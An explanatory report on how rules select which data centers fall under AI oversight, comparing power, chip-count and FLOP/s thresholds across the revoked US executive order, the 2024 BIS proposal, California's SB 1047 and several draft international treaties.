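# How to choose which data centers fall under AI safety oversight

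## What a selection rule has to decide

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, that holds computers and the electricity supply, cooling and network links they need. Many data centers store files, host websites or process payments. Some hold AI chips, which are processors specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest hold many tens of thousands of these chips. Governments and research groups have tried or proposed to oversee advanced AI partly through these sites. Such a scheme needs a selection rule, a test that decides which data centers it covers (the covered facilities). Covered facilities may then face reporting duties, security rules or inspection.

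### Why start from the building

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working on a single job. Developers put these chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results over fast links. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes the resulting data centers, which cover up to several football fields, have large cooling and power systems, cost up to several billion dollars, and go through a complex permitting process.

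A small number of data centers hold much of the world's AI computing. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, 86 sites accounted for an estimated 44 percent of it in September 2026. That share is uncertain, since Epoch AI's estimate for December is 46 percent with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The biggest sites are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers alone, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

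Models are much harder to find than data centers. A copy of a finished model can run on relatively little hardware, and as Sastry and colleagues point out, people can share it online or steal it. AI companies are easy enough to find, but regulators largely depend on what those companies report about themselves, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that the companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. The firm that runs a data center offers a second source. It is often not the firm that trains the model, and it already keeps billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware.

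Locating a data center is not enough for oversight, because an inspector still does not know which models run inside. Sastry and colleagues note that most data centers also host work other than AI. To learn more, the inspector needs the operator's cooperation or some way to compel it.

### Work done and capacity

People in this field use "compute" to mean either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into a particular model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, separates the two meanings. FLOP measures the amount of calculation, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. The paper compares FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

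A threshold in total operations (FLOP) selects models and applies to whoever trains them, while a threshold in operations per second (FLOP/s) selects facilities and applies to whoever holds the machines. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, for computing clusters (sets of machines connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job) with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023).

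Time connects the two:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × seconds of running × share of the peak that the chips achieve

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 2 × 10^19 eight-bit operations per second at peak speed, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. Real training runs fall short of the peak. At an assumed 40 percent of it, the cluster would need about five months, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need four years. A capacity threshold therefore selects sites by what they could train in a reasonable time, not by what they have trained. Sastry and colleagues treat cluster capacity and training compute as complementary measures. Someone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a model of a given size, and can use the hardware to check that developers stay within a model threshold.

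Capacity also differs from use. A site that could host a huge training run may be half idle, or may only serve users of a model trained elsewhere. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make this point about the executive order's cluster threshold, which depended only on possession of the hardware. Such a threshold is less precise than one based on use, but simpler, because the regulator doesn't have to check what the machines are doing. The rule still has to specify whether current or planned capacity counts. Epoch AI lists the power a site can already draw separately from the power its owner plans to reach, and for several of the largest sites the planned figure is much higher.

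### From chips to megawatts

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, 3.958 × 10^15, because the company normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that most users cannot take advantage of. If a rule uses FLOP/s without specifying the number format and the treatment of sparsity, operators can dispute a data center's capacity by a factor of two or more.

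A rule based on electricity could refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which is what the whole site can draw, including cooling and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for the rest, unless it has better evidence. Companies usually publish an average PUE over some period, which tends to be lower. Google's was 1.09 in 2025.

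These figures can be used to convert a chip count into megawatts. According to NVIDIA, a server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so servers with 10,000 chips draw up to 12.75 MW. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which brings IT power to about 14.5 MW. If the whole facility draws 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power, it needs about 17 to 20 MW.

| H100 chips | Peak capacity (FLOP/s, eight-bit) | Server power | IT power | Facility power |
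|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^18 | 1.3 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.7–2.0 MW |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 12.75 MW | 14.5 MW | 17–20 MW |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 127.5 MW | 145 MW | 174–203 MW |

Some published conversions differ from this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which matches the server column and excludes all other power use on the site. If a law is meant to cover sites with 10,000 H100s but sets the threshold at "10 MW of facility power", it will also cover sites with as few as about 5,000.

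The rounding matters less for newer chips, which do more computing per watt. Epoch AI puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 H100-equivalents there take only about 8 MW. New Carlisle has more power (1,037 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents), so which site ranks higher depends on whether the rule uses megawatts or FLOP/s.

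### The four choices

The example of those two sites already involves choosing which quantity to measure. FLOP/s comes closest to what the overseer cares about. Chips are easy to count for anyone who can get inside, though the rule has to specify which chips to count. Power capacity in megawatts shows up in permits, substations and cooling equipment, but it is the least reliable sign that a site is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load could equally be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. A drafter can add a condition about use, but somebody then has to establish what the load is for. For example, the White House's July 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which was meant to speed up construction and not to oversee AI, includes in its definition facilities that need more than 100 MW of new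 load dedicated to AI work.

A selection rule must also set the level at which oversight begins. The draft international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start monitoring or licensing at levels ranging from 16 H100s to 10^18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100s). Any fixed level soon becomes too loose or too strict, depending on the quantity it limits. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site just under a fixed megawatt limit could hold about four times as much computing after three years. A fixed FLOP/s limit would instead cover ever smaller and cheaper sites. Heim and Koessler, writing about model thresholds, find reasons to move them in either direction. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, which favors a lower threshold, but cheaper computing brings smaller developers over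 the threshold who can less easily meet the requirements, which favors a higher one.

The drafter also has to specify whether the threshold applies to a building, a campus or an owner. Epoch AI estimates that facility power at Abilene is about 147 MW per building. A 200 MW threshold would miss the site if it applied to each building, but the campus as a whole exceeds it several times over. Heim and colleagues prefer to regulate the legal entity that owns and operates data centers rather than the physical location. That has some merit because, by Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025. But an owner-level rule doesn't identify where the chips are, and the owner may not be the user, as at Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The terms on which AI companies rent such sites are often secret.

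The rule also has to settle who does the measuring. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their clusters. An operator knows these things exactly but may have reasons to misstate them. Outsiders have no access to the inventory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists other sources of evidence, including satellite and aerial images, documents from equipment suppliers, news reports, social media posts and inspections of suspect sites. The choice of who measures limits the choice of what to measure. An outsider who wants a chip count usually has to estimate the power first and then guess the chip type, so a rule based on chips depends heavily on declarations or inspectors, while an outsider has some hope of checking a rule based on megawatts.

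### Two errors

A selection rule, like a medical screening test, is easy to apply but crude, and it picks out cases for a closer look. Heim and Koessler call a compute threshold for models an "initial filter", and Pistillo and colleagues likewise think it should prompt scrutiny, not determine what a developer must do. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks they pose.

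Like any screening test, the rule can go wrong by missing a facility that matters or by covering one that does not. Heim and Koessler's terms are underinclusive, the danger of a high threshold, and overinclusive, the danger of a low one. For facilities it helps to keep score of the two errors separately:

Coverage = AI computing in covered facilities ÷ all AI computing that matters to the rule

Burden = number of covered facilities × cost to each

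Missing a facility lowers coverage in proportion to the facility's size, and covering one needlessly adds to the burden whether or not it has any AI chips.

Suppose a country has two AI sites with 100,000 H100s each, ten AI sites with 5,000 each, and 200 ordinary data centers of 10 to 50 MW with no AI chips. The computing at all twelve AI sites is relevant to the rule.

| Rule | Facilities covered | Of these, without AI chips | Coverage |
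|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 MW of facility power | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Over 8 MW of facility power | 212 | 200 | 100% |
| Over 4,000 AI chips | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the power threshold brings another fifth of the computing under oversight but multiplies the number of covered sites by 106. Counting chips seems to avoid this trade-off, but only if operators count honestly. If the operator of one of the two large sites failed to declare it and nobody noticed, coverage would drop to 60 percent, lower than under the crude 100 MW rule.

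How much burden is tolerable depends on what the covered facilities have to do. Sending a one-page form to 212 operators may be a minor nuisance, but placing resident inspectors at 212 sites would be absurd. Heim and Koessler's advice for models also applies to data centers. A crude measure should be paired with light, provisional duties, and, other things equal, the threshold should be higher when the duties are stricter. A drafter could also set two thresholds, a low one for declaring a site and a high one for inspecting it, but would then have to defend both.

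## The US rule for clusters above 10^20 operations per second

Executive Order 14110 introduced a capacity threshold for American data centers in October 2023. The Commerce Department spent the next year trying to make it a permanent regulation but never finished. The texts are still useful because their drafters had to specify what counts toward 10^20 operations per second, and small differences in wording change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two or more.

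### From the order to the proposed rule

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to begin requiring reports within 90 days of the order. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. One clause applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Another applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", even if they trained no models.

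The Secretary was supposed to define the technical conditions for both clauses and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the thresholds were 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. A cluster counted only if all its machines were in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between them.

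The order also used this cluster definition in its provisions for cloud companies. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a run qualified only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition. The capacity threshold narrowed a rule about models here, whereas in the reporting clause it alone determined which facilities were covered.

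On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. A firm that only owned a large cluster may not have received it. On September 11, BIS published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to follow the survey with quarterly reports from both model developers and owners of large clusters. The public had a month to comment.

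President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the US Code that CounselStack reproduces. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and there is no sign that it has issued one since. In February 2026, FR Tracker, a third-party index of federal rulemaking, still listed the September 2024 proposal as the only document in *Docket No. 240905-0231*. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy from November 2024. Neither source records a formal withdrawal.

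The proposal is probably dormant. It cited three authorities: the order, the Defense Production Act, and an older order that delegates the act's powers to Commerce. The revocation removed only the first. As long as the act remains in force, a later administration could plausibly revive the reporting duty without new legislation.

### What the definition excludes

BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster in several places. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, shows that the state's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, used the order's numbers but also changed the wording.

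| Element | Executive order (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single data center | No condition | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum, operations per second | 10^20 | Over 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| One multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations | Not mentioned |
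| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three use a theoretical maximum, so the capacity comes from the chips' data sheets. Idle machines count in full, as do chips that lose much of their speed waiting for data. The phrase "for AI training" in the BIS text may exclude hardware unsuited to training, but BIS doesn't say how to identify such hardware.

Nvidia's doubled speed figures assume sparsity, a mode that lets a chip skip calculations in which some of the numbers are zero. A reader of the order who relied on those figures could have concluded that about 25,300 H100s were enough to reach 10^20 operations per second. BIS specifies "without sparsity", which raises the number to about 50,500 H100s at the same eight-bit precision and excludes every H100 cluster between those two sizes.

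In its note on multiply-accumulates, BIS counts each one as two operations, which it describes as the industry convention. AI chips spend most of their time on these calculations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third in one step. If an operator counted that step as a single operation, its cluster would look half as large, and it could own about 101,000 H100s before reporting anything. The note removes this excuse for underreporting and doesn't exclude any operators.

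The network condition excludes AI chips that share a building but can't work efficiently on one job. Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of fast links joins them, so machines A and C belong to the same cluster if each has a fast link to B, even without a direct link to each other. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that BIS raised the required speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Common link speeds are 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s, so the change would have excluded clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which tend to be older. BIS gave no reason for the change.

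BIS also left open whether the 300 Gbit/s refers to a single link or to all of a machine's links together. A server with two 200 Gbit/s links would fall under the rule only if the links are added together. Dropping the single-site condition matters mostly for companies that link distant data centers.

### How many chips make 10^20

The most serious gap is that neither the order nor the BIS proposal specifies the number format of the operations to count. Both refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which covers every format in use. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely. An H100, for example, does about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as sixteen-bit ones.

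| Reading of 10^20 operations per second | H100s | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | 37 MW | 44–51 MW |
| Eight-bit, without sparsity | 50,500 | 73 MW | 88–103 MW |
| Sixteen-bit, without sparsity | 101,000 | 147 MW | 176–206 MW |

Whether a company with 70,000 H100s must report its cluster depends on the numerical precision used to calculate capacity. The cluster's capacity is about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second at eight-bit precision, which is above the threshold, but about 0.7 × 10^20 at sixteen-bit precision, which is below it. The company could defend either figure. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip supports, while "for AI training" suggests a format that developers train with, and they use more than one.

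Newer chips make the problem worse because some also support four-bit arithmetic. If a chip's speed doubles each time the numbers get half as long, its four-bit capacity is four times its sixteen-bit capacity, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold varies fourfold depending on which format is used. A drafter could solve this by adding one line that specifies the format.

A cluster that performs exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40 percent of its peak speed. The cluster threshold therefore covers facilities that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. Models trained on biological data have a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which the same cluster would reach in less than 17 minutes at full speed, or about 42 minutes at 40 percent.

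A cluster with a tenth of the threshold capacity could also train a reportable model, in about 290 days at 40 percent of its peak. The order would have required the developer to report the model, but the regulator would have had no separate report on the cluster to check the developer's report against.

### What companies would have had to do

The proposed rule applied to any American individual or organization, including the foreign branches of American companies. Anyone who crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, had to email BIS by a fixed date each quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the recipient had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

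A company with nothing further to report still had to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters, nearly two years, before it could leave the reporting system. Mayer Brown notes that failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine alone would be trivial for the owner of 50,000 H100s.

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, or about 333 hours per company if there are 15. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but added that the Secretary would update the technical conditions, which might keep the number down. The agency was therefore prepared to raise the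 threshold to limit the burden. It did not estimate how much computing the threshold covered, or how much coverage would be lost by raising it.

The estimate also doesn't separate models from clusters, and models would probably have accounted for most of the work. BIS listed four topics that its questions had to address: training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other information about safety, reliability and national security. The list didn't mention a cluster's location or total computing power, even though the order required companies to report both and BIS repeated that requirement in its introduction. BIS could have asked about these as well, but based on the list alone, a firm that only rented out its cluster would have received questions designed for model developers.

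The wording of the proposal also differed from that of the order. The order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, while the operative text of the proposal applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Under a literal reading of that text, a company would report a cluster only when it got it, but the introduction to the proposal suggests that companies must keep filing for as long as they meet the conditions.

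### Objections in the public comments

Several commenters noticed this last problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), asked BIS to clarify whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. CCIA (2024), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, proposed that the owner should only have to confirm that the cluster is still running. BIS had already promised in its introduction to the rule that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but it had not written this into the regulation itself. Adding it would have been easy and would have removed much of the recurring work for clusters, which change less often than models.

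The main complaint was about workload. CCIA wrote that 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates" the effort. The Chamber and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, said much the same, citing their members' experience. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would also have accepted one every six months. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

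None of the three offered its own estimate. The Chamber also wrongly treated 333 hours as the maximum per company, when spreading the same 5,000 hours over fewer than 15 companies would mean more work for each. Even if BIS's estimate were ten times too low, the total would be 50,000 hours a year, or about 25 full-time staff, which is a modest cost when shared among companies that can afford tens of thousands of AI chips. The Chamber expected the work to involve AI evaluation teams and people running red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This supports the view that models accounted for most of the work.

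SIIA worried that the requirements might also burden start-ups. The cluster threshold seems unlikely to affect them, because 50,000 H100s are so expensive, but a start-up that rents a large cluster could still cross the model threshold.

The objections about security are stronger. Companies would have had to send their notifications by email, and the full reports would have described how they protect their most valuable models. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email is of little use if an attacker can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software suppliers. CCIA and the Chamber also asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether it would. BIS had already said it would keep the reports confidential under the Defense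 Production Act, but that legal duty wouldn't protect them from hackers. A register of the country's largest AI clusters would be an attractive target even if companies reported less often.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent way to measure compute. Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, but those principles are about the amount of computing used to train a model. Neither association addressed which number format to use for a cluster's capacity, so their proposal would not have resolved that ambiguity.

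Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) rejected the approach altogether. The think tank argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it may perform better and be more dangerous than a larger one. It wanted thresholds based on performance. It also feared that reporting duties would heavily burden open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns a model. These criticisms of the model threshold are reasonable, but they don't apply well to the cluster threshold, because a data center has no benchmark performance until somebody trains a model in it, and one purpose of looking at facilities is to know about them before that happens.

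The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued that the rule should do more. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips, down to the individual chip. Chip makers would report large sales, data centers would report the type and number of their chips, and BIS could compare the two. Within a year, chip sellers would also have to start checking chips' locations remotely by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. The registry would address a weakness of the BIS proposal, which relied on companies to report themselves and included no independent count. But it would also create duties for chip makers and for data centers that don't train AI models, and Chaudhry gives no estimate of the cost.

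In a footnote, Chaudhry suggests that 10^19 operations per second may be a better threshold, because that is roughly the capacity needed to perform 10^26 operations in one quarter. This assumes that the chips run near their peak. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster would need a capacity of about 3.2 × 10^19, or 16,000 H100s at eight-bit precision. A threshold of 10^19 would cover clusters of about 5,050 H100s or more, many of which would need most of a year to train a reportable model.

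BIS never published a response to any of this. Agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, and here there was none.

### California and later federal measures

SB 1047 used the same threshold to regulate how operators dealt with customers, but did not require operators to report their clusters. According to the California Legislature's summary of a late version, an operator needed written procedures for any customer whose use of the cluster would be enough to train a model covered by the bill. An Assembly committee analysis, California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, describes these as "know your customer" requirements, like those for banks, and says operators also had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for such a model.

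The bill therefore selected operators by capacity first, and then their customers by use. This was more precise than the federal rule and gave most of the extra work to operators with very large customers, but it required operators to monitor how much computing each customer used. Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that SB 1047, unlike the executive order, did not require the capacity to be in a single data center. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

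California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting for large AI developers, but mentions no duties for cluster operators.

Federal measures since the revocation have used other criteria. The July 2025 permitting order in the Federal Register (2025) selects data centers by electrical load. Export controls come closer to a capacity threshold, but they govern where chips may go and don't require American facilities to report. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes a now-defunct rule from the last days of the Biden administration that restricted exports of AI chips by country and set a compute threshold for models.

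A draft export rule that circulated in early 2026 would have made approval depend partly on how much computing power the end user requested, according to PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg. The administration withdrew it in March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

None of these later measures selects American facilities by operations per second. An unenacted bill in Congress or a state legislature may do so, but no prominent rule in US law does.

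### How many sites exceed the threshold now

In its 2024 estimate, BIS thought it possible that no company exceeded the thresholds. Today's largest sites far exceed the cluster threshold. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second at eight-bit precision, which is 22 times the threshold. Google's Pryor (North), the fifth-largest site by computing capacity, has 637,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 12 times the threshold. Even at sixteen-bit precision, each of the top five sites exceeds the threshold more than six times over.

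Epoch AI's totals also imply a rough minimum of 17 sites above the threshold at eight-bit precision, assuming that their chips are no less efficient than H100s. Its 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in total. The five with the most power account for 3.9 gigawatts, leaving about 11.2 gigawatts for the other 91, none of which has more than 473 MW. At least 12 of those 91 must have more than 73 MW, the IT power that 50,500 H100s need, because otherwise the 91 sites could not total 11.2 gigawatts. Adding the top five brings the minimum to 17.

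The real number is probably several dozen. The 91 smaller sites average 123 MW, well above 73 MW. Newer chips also need less power, and at the Stargate site in Abilene about 41 MW is enough to reach 10^20 operations per second. Epoch AI's database also covers only part of the world's AI computing. However, some of its sites are outside the United States, including two in Malaysia, and an American rule would apply to those only if an American company held the cluster.

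A site could also contain several clusters, or machines that don't qualify as a cluster at all, because Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. This hardly matters for the largest sites. A single building at Abilene, with about 147 MW of facility power, would hold roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the threshold without its neighbors.

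The number of companies has grown much less than these figures suggest. The five largest sites by computing capacity have five different owners (SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google), but companies like these also own many of the other large sites. Since the BIS proposal required reports from companies, the number of respondents might still be close to the 15 the agency expected, but each would have far more clusters to describe.

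## Draft treaties that count chips, from 16 upward

The American cluster threshold comes to about 50,500 H100s at eight-bit precision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a threshold of 16 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. Their draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist yet, and they call their numbers best guesses.

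The draft works mainly by limiting training. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. People could evade these limits by training models on hardware nobody knew about, so the draft also requires all but the smallest groups of AI chips to be kept in monitored buildings, with a threshold of 16 chips.

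### What counts as a covered cluster

A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same physical location, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together over a network.

The capacity limit is 1.58 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a secret training run over many small clusters. Under this limit, a chip as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory counts as two H100s, so nine of them would be a covered cluster.

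The definition avoids the dispute over number formats that the US rule left open. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. At eight-bit precision the speed doubles and the length halves, so the score stays the same. Like the BIS proposal, the formula excludes sparsity and counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

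The text is less precise about ownership and location. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, with no requirement that they share an owner. Under a literal reading, two unrelated firms that each keep ten H100s in a shared data center would together have a covered cluster. The text also leaves unclear whether two eight-chip servers, a natural purchase for a small lab, are covered. Sixteen is not "greater than 16", but the clause that exempts small holders describes them as having less than 16.

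Two servers with eight H100s each draw at most 20.4 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the electricity use of 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes, so 16 H100s use about as much as 18 homes.

### Why 16

The main reason given is the time a small cluster would need to break the training limits. The paper assumes that chips run at half their eight-bit peak, which it calls realistic but optimistic.

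| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 operations (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore do a run that needs approval, but would need two years to finish a banned one. With 100 chips, it would take under four months. These times support a low threshold, but not 16 in particular, since 8 chips would take four years and 32 would take one.

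The calculation also omits the draft's separate limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model. Scher and colleagues set that limit at 10^23 operations because people have already downloaded many powerful models and could modify them. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 in 73 days, so the margin for unmonitored clusters is much smaller under this limit than the two years suggest.

The other reasons are practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old game consoles would not reach the threshold. A 25 Gbit/s link is also faster than internet connections outside data centers. The authors also doubt that governments could enforce a much lower threshold. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.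 They concede that even a threshold of 16 will be challenging to enforce, and that it might still have to drop to 8.

### What owners would have to do

The duties fall on governments, which would have to impose them on owners. Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and network links, plus serial numbers where available. The country would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction.

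Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitoring would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If inspectors could not rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

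The draft contradicts itself on timing. Its main text gives 120 days for every covered cluster, but the timetable in an appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, reaches those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and then allows two years for the rest. The appendix seems more realistic, given the draft's account of how hard small clusters are to find.

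Many sites hold AI chips alongside other computers. Under the draft, countries would "aim to avoid" this because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. According to the draft's commentary, however, separating the machines might be more inconvenient than monitoring the AI chips where they are, so many mixed sites could probably remain.

Military and intelligence sites may exceed the threshold without doing any AI work. They would still be covered, but the technical body could use more automated monitoring there and give foreign inspectors less access. The proposal acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair.

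Holders below the threshold may keep their chips anywhere and train models with up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone. They lose the exemption if they combine their chips into a larger set, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for a banned training run. The owner of a covered cluster can't avoid oversight by splitting it up. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but the draft doesn't require a register of individual chips.

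### Two drafts with higher limits

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the similar aim of preventing anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a license for data centers of 10^17 FLOP/s or more and prohibit any above 10^19 FLOP/s.

The third proposal is in the appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published through the Future of Life Institute in 2025. He suggests that chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s should send data about their activity to a remote "governor" and need its regular permission to keep computing. He also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which anyone may run a model. This does not cap the size of a site, so a site with more than 10^20 FLOP/s could apparently comply by running several separate models, each below the limit. Koopmanschap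 and Barten list Aguirre's limit in the same row as the 10^19 limit in *A Narrow Path*, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

| Draft | Limit | Consequence | H100-equivalents (eight-bit) | H100s if the limit means sixteen-bit | Server power (eight-bit count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Monitored facility | 16 | 16 | 20 kW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | License | 51 | 101 | 64 kW |
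| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | Remote permission | 505 | 1,010 | 640 kW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition | 5,050 | 10,100 | 6.4 MW |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 FLOP/s | Maximum speed for running a model | 50,500 | 101,000 | 64 MW |

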